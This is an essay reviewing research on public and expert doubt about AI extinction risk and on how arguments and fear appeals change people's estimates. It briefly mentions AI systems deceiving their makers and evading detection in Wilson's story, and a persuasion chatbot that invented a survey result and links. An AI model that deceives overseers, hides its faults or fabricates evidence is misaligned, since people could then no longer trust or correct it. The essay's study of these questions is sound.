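Bengio's account is evidence about identity, since he was a university professor and describes his motives as purely scientific for most of his career. There is less evidence about money. In Field's survey of AI experts, people in industry were only slightly more likely than academics to say that others overstate the risks, and there were too few of them to rule out chance. This doesn't suggest that company pay is the main source of experts' doubts, though academics can own shares or hope for jobs in industry. Interviews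 can't settle the matter either, since few people would tell an interviewer that their salary had influenced their judgement, and many might not know.

Several people have described the fear of ridicule. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it "was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". PauseAI also says that people laughed when somebody first raised extinction from AI at the White House. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in public to sound sensible but express fear in private, according to a CNN transcript in Zuesse (2026), *How could AI produce catastrophe, and what can prevent that?* If he is right, the public is hearing less worry than these people feel. Each of them may also think that the others aren't worried, as the young researcher does in Ivanov's story. An anonymous survey could test this by asking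 AI researchers to estimate the risk themselves and to guess their colleagues' average estimate.

Scientists may also play down a danger because their profession teaches them to. Bengio describes a disagreement in 1939 between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought the cautious response was to play this down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would happen and prepare. Fermi's habit helps keep weak claims out of scientific journals, but it is a bad way to decide whether to take precautions, because a 10% chance of something terrible is a lot.

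### Group loyalty and unwelcome solutions

Most people have no career in AI to protect, but they do have friends, neighbours and political allies. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale University, argues that people tend to accept or reject evidence according to what their group believes, which he calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but someone who expresses an opinion their group rejects can lose friends. Agreeing with the group can therefore be in a person's interest even when the group is wrong.

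In one of Kahan's experiments, which had about 1,100 American participants, some saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. A smaller share of the users improved (75%, compared with 84% of the others), but this is easy to miss because more of them improved in total. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to notice. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime. In that version, even people who were good with numbers often got the answer wrong if the right one went against their politics, and the gap between the parties was wider among them than among people who were bad with numbers. Later replications also found that politics affected the answers, but they haven't reliably found that skill with numbers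 makes the effect larger.

Group loyalty can influence people's views on whether AI could cause human extinction only if they know what their group is supposed to think. In 2023 most Americans had barely heard of the idea, so they had little group opinion to follow. Ivanov's programmer shows how a group position might begin. He doesn't dispute any step of the argument, but he doesn't want to be the sort of person he thinks makes it.

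People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, who called this solution aversion, tested it in 2014 by showing Americans a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. Some participants read that the solution was government regulation, while others read about free-market solutions such as green technology. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the solution was regulation, and 55% did when it was the free market. Another experiment found a similar effect among liberals, as those who favoured strict gun control thought violent break-ins were less common when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws.

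Most proposals for preventing AI extinction involve a ban, a pause or some other government power over companies. A person who distrusts government might reject the danger for that reason. Somebody on the left might do the same if the remedy seemed to be a licence that only the largest companies could obtain. It is reasonable to want strong evidence before accepting a costly policy, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but it is a mistake to conclude that the danger is small because the policy would be bad. Solution aversion could also work in reverse. People who already want to restrain technology companies might find the danger more believable because it supports their position.

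### Party and gender

Kahan, and Campbell and Kay, studied climate change and guns, and the stories about AI careers come from a handful of prominent people. Polls about party and gender, by contrast, measure what large numbers of people think about AI. In the United States, they show that the left has become more concerned relative to the right. In late 2021, 45% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 31% of Democrats. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. In YouGov's polls, liberals went from slightly less concerned about extinction than conservatives in 2023 to much more concerned by September 2026.

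The issue is therefore becoming more partisan, although in the POLITICO poll described earlier, people on the right and left were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The partisan gap is too recent to show that group loyalty caused it. Liberals may instead have become more worried because they don't trust the people now running the government or the AI companies to control AI, and conservatives who trust the government more could reasonably worry less. If Kahan's theory is right, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely, because they know best what their side thinks. Pollsters could check this with the data they already have.

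Rethink Priorities found that women in the general public tend to be more worried about AI than men, and experts show the same difference. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 63% of male AI experts and 36% of female ones thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Both groups worked in the field, so a career in AI can't by itself explain why the men were more optimistic. However, the question covered every effect of AI, and a woman who expected it to increase discrimination might not expect it to kill anyone.

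Kahan developed his theory partly to explain why white men worry less than other Americans about many dangers, from pollution to guns. He and his colleagues found that the difference came largely from white men who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, and argued that these men were defending activities that gave them status. Some men may play down the dangers of AI for a similar reason, since men built the industry and mostly run it. To test this, pollsters would have to ask about these values and AI in the same survey.

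### The same charge against believers

The same pressures that might lead an AI engineer to doubt the danger could lead a safety researcher to believe in it. If AI turned out to be safe, she would lose her purpose, her standing among colleagues and perhaps her income. Someone who had given up a good job to warn people about AI would find it especially hard to accept that it was safe.

Hamiel, a sceptic, makes this charge against people who warn of extinction. He says they live in bubbles where they hear mostly from one another. He also thinks they suffer from audience capture, in which a speaker keeps repeating whatever attracts attention, and he cites the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an example. He isn't surprised by Hubinger's estimate, because Hubinger once worked for Yudkowsky's organisation. Hubinger's colleagues there may have influenced him, or he may have taken the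 job because he was already worried, and Hamiel gives no data to show which.

People who warn about AI risk can have financial incentives too. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has support from the Gates Foundation and from two funders concerned with existential risk, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Such funders have little reason to pay for research into a danger that doesn't exist. Yet Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because he thinks his research points to a technical solution. He would be unlikely to say this if he were exaggerating the danger to please his funders, although believing in his own solution also suits him. But he also called on companies, in his interview with CBS News, to stop developing more capable systems.

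The most common reply to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing is that many people who give them do so against their own financial interest. Coxon left a company that was making its employees rich. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. PauseAI adds that many worried scientists have nothing to gain, and that AI companies said almost nothing about the risk until May 2023. That near-silence counts against the idea that the companies invented the fear as marketing, though it is little evidence of what they have done since.

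Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. People also want things other than money. Coxon's resignation post had 174.5 million views, according to Zuesse, and some people would give up a large salary for that much attention. This doesn't show that Coxon wanted attention, and he could hardly have warned the public without attracting some.

Another version of the charge is that safety researchers prefer grand dangers to ordinary ones. In Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, a report on a large AI conference, the journalist Alex Reisner complains that Bengio spoke about AI deceiving its makers in the future but not about fake videos or the harm chatbots are already doing to people's mental health. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar criticism there in a speech called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?". Working on preventing extinction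 may well make a person feel more important than working on fake videos would. But that person could also have chosen the subject because extinction would be so much worse, and we can judge that choice only by the arguments about the size of each danger.

Public quarrels make it harder for anyone to back down. Alexander accuses Steven Pinker of having thought, at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019, that AI was unlikely to get much more intelligent, and calls his public writing on the subject dishonourable. Whether or not that is fair, Pinker would now have to change his mind in front of people waiting to say they were right. Alexander would face the same embarrassment if AI progress stopped.

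Some critics call the AI safety community a doomsday cult. PauseAI answers that the community is large and varied, with no single leader, rituals or dogma. That is a fair answer to the word "cult", but a group without a leader can still reward agreement and make disagreement awkward. A shared belief that the world may soon end could make disagreement even harder, since anyone who urges calm may seem to be putting lives at risk.

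People who make the comparison often expect believers to cling to their prophecy after it fails. This expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger and two colleagues about followers of Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that flying saucers would rescue them from a flood in December 1954. According to The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails*, psychologists joined the group to observe it, and reported that when no flood came the members believed more firmly than before and tried harder to win converts. Festinger drew on the case repeatedly in his 1957 book on dissonance.

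Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that nearly the opposite happened. Martin took back her prediction, the group broke up and its members stopped trying to convert people. According to Kelly, the members had been looking for converts well before the date of the flood, and the psychologists interfered with the group, for instance by faking psychic messages. One of the psychologists posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the climax of the story. If Kelly is right, the most famous example of believers defying the evidence is really a case of people giving up a belief fairly quickly when it failed.

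Forecasts about AI are harder to disprove than Martin's prediction of a flood. Coxon says the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that would still be consistent with everyone surviving until 2031. But anyone who had put the chance at 50% should then be less confident in the reasoning behind that estimate. Researchers could record people's estimates now and later see who lowers them and who only moves the date.

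## What happens when people are given the argument

Explaining the argument should change many minds if people doubt that AI could cause human extinction mainly because they haven't heard it, but few if their doubt comes from fear, professional pride or group loyalty. Several researchers have presented the argument to people and recorded how their answers changed. On average, people moved slightly towards believing in the danger, but the studies with the weakest designs tend to report the largest changes.

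### How far people move

The best evidence comes from the University of Zurich's experiments with headlines about AI, which Hoes and Gilardi ran between February and June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the messages would differ in content but not in tone. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms, or to be capable of causing them.

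The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points (about 6% of the scale's range) in the third. The third experiment also used a 1-to-10 scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested, since testing dozens of hypotheses is likely to produce some effects by chance. Hoes and Gilardi also say that their capability question may have mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Some participants may have concluded that an AI catastrophe would be worse, not that it was more likely.

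*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a test of arguments about AI risk by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group questioned about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one argument, and then estimated the probability again. AI Impacts used ten real arguments and an irrelevant one about music.

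Of the 500 participants in the main round, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, anyone who changed their estimate would be as likely to lower it as raise it, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

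Many of the changes were probably noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People changed their estimates more, in both directions, when they answered with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. The format also affected their first answers, which averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. People who chose from buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the survey, thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem respectable.

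The Existential Risk Observatory found larger changes when it used news articles and videos. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch participants in groups of 50 and gave each group one item, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 it tested seven newer items on 350 Americans, and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

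| Item | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | 8 | 0.7 |
| TIME, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
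| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | 4 | 0.9 |

Barten founded the Observatory, which still published the poor result for his own article. With only 50 people per item, a few can change the average a lot, and the Observatory suspects this happened with CNN and Fox News.

The Observatory also asked participants to name three likely causes of extinction before and after seeing the item, and counted the item as effective if they added AI to their list or ranked it higher. The share who did so in 2023 ranged from about 30% for Fox News to 52% for The Economist. But the Observatory grouped people who ranked AI lower afterwards with those who hadn't changed. If AI Impacts had scored its main round this way, it would have reported that the arguments worked on 20% of people and left out the 15% who went the other way.

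A live event had an effect of similar size. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these attendees, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 8,500 tries, so something about the evening changed people's answers.

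The size of the change is less certain. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. A change from 59% to 61% was therefore recorded as a rise of 20 points. The median rose from 50% to 70% because it crossed into the next range, but the average rose by only about six points. Participants also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to intervene could give a high answer and still think extinction unlikely.

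The audience was unusual too, because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the least impressed were the most likely to skip the second, the real change was smaller than the reported one.

### Telling researchers what they want to hear

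The Harvard result is especially open to demand effects, in which people give the answers the researcher seems to want. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people answered the second survey just after hearing him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have felt pressure to give a higher number, though the survey was anonymous.

A control group would do little to solve this problem. A better check would be to have someone unconnected to the event survey the attendees a few weeks later on several topics, including this one.

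Asking people the same question before and after they read a frightening article makes a study's purpose fairly obvious. Hoes and Gilardi reduced this problem by comparing separate groups of people. Repeating a question can also hide a real change, because some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

The argument about music is a rough check for demand effects. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Anyone who raised their estimate to please the researchers should have done so after reading about music too. Eight of the ten real arguments did better than the music argument at raising estimates, which suggests that content made some difference. But this is weak evidence, because the music argument would have landed in the bottom three about 27% of the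 time even if content made no difference.

Demand effects are hardest to rule out when researchers ask people directly whether they have changed their minds. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and then asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who said much more. About 80% said they now supported federal regulation more.

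Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand and had no control group. Someone who was already worried might tick "more concerned" just to say that AI is worrying. Twenty participants were friends and relatives, whom Wilson thanks for putting up with months of conversation about AI risk, so they knew what he hoped to hear. In the studies that asked people for an estimate twice, far fewer raised it (33% at Harvard and 20% in AI Impacts' main round). Being more concerned is not the same as giving a higher probability, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of Wilson's 79% came from the way he asked.

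He also misreads his standardised effect of 0.228, which he says shows that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. The number measures how much the four groups differed from one another. It would be the same if concern after reading had been lower by an equal amount in every group.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence when people choose whether to answer. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* introduces a chatbot that replies to people's reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone. ("X-risk" means existential risk, and "pilling" someone is slang for converting them.) Users can rate how far it changed their minds, up to "completely changed my mind". The chatbot's maker worries that people who leave a rating may not be typical, and says that some gave it zero because they already agreed, so a zero could come from a firm believer or a firm sceptic.

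One user caught the chatbot inventing a survey result and linking to pages that did not exist. Another asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. The maker answered that the chatbot works because its arguments are valid, but kept its instructions private out of concern that altered versions could argue for falsehoods. None of these studies can settle that question, because they measure whether people changed their views, not whether they had good reason to.

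### Newcomers and experts

At the Harvard event, people who had heard little about the subject moved the most.

| Heard about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Sensible people would behave like this, since anyone who already knows an argument has presumably taken it into account. The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as everyone else. But only two of the ten experts changed their answer, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares also asked people only after the event how much they had known before it. Someone who had just learned a lot might think they had known very little, which would exaggerate the difference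 between newcomers and everyone else.

Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares think this is evidence that people really changed their beliefs. It may be, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

Field found that AI experts hardly changed their views. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. Three were warnings: an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an essay about dangerous technologies by computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule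 out chance.

Field suggests that the experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. His experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the reading and the questions after it, about 22 for each text, so he could have missed a modest effect. An expert who has already considered and rejected an argument also has little reason to change their mind after reading it again for five minutes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because most of Field's participants barely knew some of the main ideas in AI safety. If newcomers always changed their views as readily as Soares's audience did, these experts should have changed theirs more.

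Message length may explain part of the difference. Soares had about an hour, including questions, while Field's participants had a short excerpt. The Observatory noticed that longer articles tended to get more people to name AI as a cause of extinction, and the trend was similar but weaker for videos. But the Observatory tested only a handful of each, and a Washington Post article did much worse than a Salon article of similar length.

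### Which arguments worked best

The best-known argument for AI risk is that people will lose control of capable systems with the wrong goals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls this argument "competent non-aligned agents". It did reasonably well in the group's survey but didn't come first.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control: people using the power of AI for bad ends, AI giving people catastrophic tools, and events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new and superior kind of agent came next. Two of the least effective arguments were that nobody understands how AI systems work inside and that AI will have large effects of some kind. An appeal to expert opinion came last, perhaps because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, which was lower than many participants' own estimates.

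This order could easily change if someone repeated the survey. About 45 people read each argument, so with typical results nine would move up and seven down. Two or three people answering differently could change an argument's rank by several places.

Participants' opinions of the arguments were no better a guide to which ones changed minds. On average, they rated every argument between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was, and the one about music ranked third. People may have been rating how reasonable a text sounded, even if it had nothing to do with danger. A campaigner who picks the slogan a focus group likes best could therefore pick one that changes nobody's mind.

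Wilson's results are broadly similar to AI Impacts' ranking, but the evidence is just as weak. Of the four texts, the one that scored highest for increased concern (1.88) was a story in which companies and governments gradually hand decisions to AI because their competitors are doing the same. They correct the faults they can see, while the systems learn to avoid getting caught. The lowest-scoring text (1.24) explained that AI systems pursue their goals literally and tend to seek resources whatever the goal. If all four texts were equally effective, differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

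Wilson's story and AI Impacts' most effective arguments both feature familiar institutions, which may make them easier to imagine than a machine with strange goals. A story also has the advantage of showing one event leading to another. Wilson could have separated the effect of familiar institutions from the effect of storytelling by telling the "literal goals" argument as a story too.

Field's experts rated Russell's explanation more plausible and convincing than the other readings. Some participants complained that their reading extrapolated a graph far into the future or dramatized events, so a vivid scenario may help with the general public but irritate specialists. Yudkowsky's article for TIME, which demanded a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, produced the largest rise in the Observatory's 2023 tests. An uncompromising message evidently doesn't always put people off, at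 least in the few minutes before they answer a survey.

### One side or both

Most of these studies used one-sided messages, which give reasons to believe in the danger and leave out the objections. A two-sided message includes the objections, with or without replies. AI Impacts tried a version without replies by listing counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 7 raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 didn't change them.

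If the text had no effect, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about 1% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the main round's split of 100 to 75, even though it comes from far fewer people. But AI Impacts added and removed the counterarguments between rounds instead of assigning them at random within one round, so something else about the rounds could have contributed to the difference.

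People who lowered their estimates may have been reasonable, since reading a good objection for the first time should make someone less confident. The survey also presented the objections last and left them unanswered. One reader of the survey suggested adding a reply to each objection, which would show whether people were responding to the objections' content or merely to their existence.

At the two-sided Harvard event, Soares replied to objections that Kestin had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data and so may be better at interpreting human goals. Estimates still rose, which suggests that objections needn't stop people from being persuaded when a capable speaker can answer them. But the event differed from AI Impacts' survey in so many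 other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

People who hear the argument in a formal debate also hear sceptics answer it. On 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued before an audience in Canada that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against them. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, the organiser's record, lists the sceptics as the winners.

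The vote is poor evidence that the sceptics had the better arguments. According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system broke down and the audience had to vote later by email, so nobody outside the organisation knows how many took part. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, because if both sides were equally persuasive, the side that started with more support would still appear to lose narrowly. If one person in ten on each side switched, the believers would lose 6.7% of the audience and gain 3.3%, falling from 67% to 63.6%, which is almost exactly the reported result.

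The net change was three percentage points, which Munk Debates (2023) wrongly announced as only 3% of the audience having changed their opinions. In that example, 10% of the audience would have switched, but most of the switches would have cancelled out.

Von Wendt, who does his own outreach on AI risk and admits he is heavily biased, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He thinks they lost ground because their arguments were new and difficult for most of the audience, while Mitchell relied on points everybody knows, such as that people have always feared new technology. One commenter preferred the sceptics' arguments but moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because the sceptics said nothing he hadn't heard before.

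Even if leaving out the objections persuades more people at first, the effect may not last, because they will probably hear the objections later from a friend or a newspaper, when nobody is there to reply. A fair test would randomly give people the argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies, then show everyone the same sceptical article a week later and ask for their estimates again.

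### Whether the change lasts

None of these studies shows whether people still held their new views a week later. Field and the Observatory both list this among the limits of their work. The Observatory has instead relied on general research into newspaper opinion pieces. In a report on its 2021 results, it wrote that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading such a piece and that about half of these changes last.

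If the same were true of its own tests, about 3.4 points of the 6.8-point rise in 2022 would have lasted, but there is no particular reason to expect this. People may be reminded of their opinion about a tax, for example, whenever politicians argue about it, while someone who thinks about AI extinction for a few minutes in a paid survey may never think about it again. But a person who has once taken the idea seriously may pay more attention to later news about AI, and so become more convinced over time.

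Repeated surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory show that awareness of the risk is rising anyway, so a follow-up would need a control group even more than the original studies did.

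## Fear, hope and the belief that something can be done

People who accept that AI could cause human extinction may still do nothing about it. Campaigners have to decide whether to frighten them, encourage them or try both. Health researchers have argued about the same choice since the 1950s, and have run far more experiments on it than anyone has run on messages about AI risk.

The idea that fear can backfire dates to at least 1953, when the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people react to messages that make them anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, people may stop paying attention, attack the person giving the message, or forget it and play down the danger. PauseAI's guide describes similar reactions to warnings about AI. Yet frightening messages often work, so researchers needed a theory to explain why only some frightened people act on a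 warning.

### From threat to action or defence

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into doing something. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), Kim Witte proposed that people respond to one in two steps, an explanation called the extended parallel process model.

People who hear a warning first judge the threat, which depends on how bad the danger is (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the threat seems minor or remote, they ignore the warning. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy, which depends on whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to do it (self-efficacy).

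| Threat | Efficacy | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | Ignore the message |
| High | High | Act to reduce the danger |
| High | Low | Act to reduce the fear |

Suppose a smoker reads that cigarettes will probably kill her. If she thinks nicotine patches work and she could stick to them, she has a good reason to buy some. If she has tried to quit five times and expects to fail again, she can still get rid of the fear by avoiding such articles, deciding that the risk is exaggerated or getting annoyed with the people who write them. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that health messages can backfire in this way if they don't explain how to reduce the risk.

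An extinction message describes the most severe danger possible, but often gives people little to do about it. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he could do nothing to control AI, lacked self-efficacy. Someone who thinks China would build dangerous AI even if America stopped lacks response efficacy. The model predicts that either of them would become defensive if a message frightened them enough. Unlike terror management theory, it also explains how to prevent this, by giving them a response they believe in.

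The model doesn't treat every sceptic as defensive. Someone who finds the argument weak stops at the first step and has no fear to control. A frightened person who has convinced himself there is no danger may say exactly the same things, but a believable solution should make him more willing to admit the danger. It should make little difference to someone who was never afraid.

### Whether fear backfires

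*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the main meta-analysis of fear appeals, pooled the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, with a standardised effect of 0.29. With an effect of that size, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average.

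Messages that included an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. This supports the model's prediction that efficacy helps. But messages without an efficacy statement did not backfire on average, since their effect was still clearly above zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals did more harm than good on average. They also found no support for terror management theory's predictions about messages that mention death.

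Frightening messages did backfire in some experiments. In a 1966 experiment with 52 smokers, the message had an effect of −1.57 even though it included an efficacy statement. Small samples will produce some results like this by chance. It is hard to say how many were real, because Tannenbaum and colleagues attributed about 85% of the variation between samples to real differences, while the figure was 23% in a later meta-analysis with stricter entry rules.

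These results are an imperfect test for a backfire, because a message that leaves out efficacy doesn't tell people that nothing can help, and most smokers already know that quitting would. The later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), therefore looked separately at messages that cast doubt on their own advice. One warned people about HIV and then told them that they could become infected even if they used a condom. In 17 comparisons, these messages still had a small positive effect of 0.23. Messages that described the recommended action as difficult had an effect of 0.09, which was too close to zero to rule out chance.

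Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two kinds of efficacy, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended response would work and 0.18 when they didn't. Adding a statement that people were capable of the response made no measurable difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without). Witte's model implies that people need both beliefs, but participants may already have been confident that they could carry out the response.

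This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The two meta-analyses share an author and many of the same studies. In most comparisons, researchers had not randomly assigned which messages included an efficacy statement, so messages with one may have differed in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of efficacy independently. Women in that experiment read about the need for exercise, and according to Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures, fear worked best when the message contained no efficacy statement (1.42), but each version had only 40 participants.

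*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which critics say that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Much of the disagreement is about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference. A 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, summarised by Bigsby and Albarracín, found no reliable effect of fear on behaviour overall (0.11), but a larger effect when both kinds of efficacy were high than when either was low. The efficacy result comes from only six comparisons.

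We also don't know how well any of this applies to AI. Most of the experiments were about health, where people can protect themselves by following the advice, but nobody can protect themselves from extinction by changing their own habits. The nearest equivalent is messages about the environment and society, where one person's efforts also make little difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for these, from 13 samples, while Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06 for environmental messages, compared with 0.55 for cancer.

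### An experiment with fear and hope about AI

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles about AI. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that powerful future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or they escaped control. The fear article described only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

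The fear article raised ratings of extinction risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 2% of the control group chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. With about 300 people in each group, that difference is too large to put down to chance. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. They found the article less credible than readers found the others, and it might have raised ratings further if they had trusted it more.

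Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, and people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely still. The hope article aroused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by making regulation look more effective and by being more believable.

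The fear article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fearful readers were more likely to support a pause, and hopeful readers were less likely to. Older people and women also supported it more. People who read either the fear or the hope article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months.

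As in the health experiments, fear worked without efficacy. Readers of the fear article gave the highest risk ratings of any group and supported regulation more than people who had read nothing. Witte's model would predict a defensive reaction, since the article is the closest thing in the experiment to a message with high threat and low efficacy. The only possible sign of one is that readers found the article less credible, but it is also reasonable to be wary of an article that leaves out everything reassuring.

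Roniger used only one article for each emotion. She wrote all three herself to keep them similar, but acknowledges that they differed in other ways. For instance, the hope article contained facts about safety work that the fear article lacked, and these could have changed people's minds whatever they felt. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a similar limitation as evidence about emotion. It gives some participants a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks, to check whether one reading session can measurably change people's views. This can show that alarming material has an effect, but not whether the fear or the information caused it.

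The findings about what drove support are weaker than the comparisons between articles, because Roniger could randomly assign which article people read but not whether they felt afraid or believed in regulation. People who already wanted a federal agency would probably say it would work, which would produce the same correlation. She also measured many outcomes, so a few of her results could be flukes. She acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, that her statistical analysis was messy, and that it is hard to draw solid recommendations from this study alone. The dissertation is unpublished, and it measured what people said right after reading, not what they did.

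### Hope can also mean leaving it to others

Hope and efficacy can have opposite effects on people's willingness to act. A reader may feel hopeful because they believe capable people are already solving the problem, which is a good reason to leave it to them. That would explain why hopeful participants in Roniger's study were less keen on a pause. A campaigner who wants people to act has to persuade them that a response would work and that it won't happen without them.

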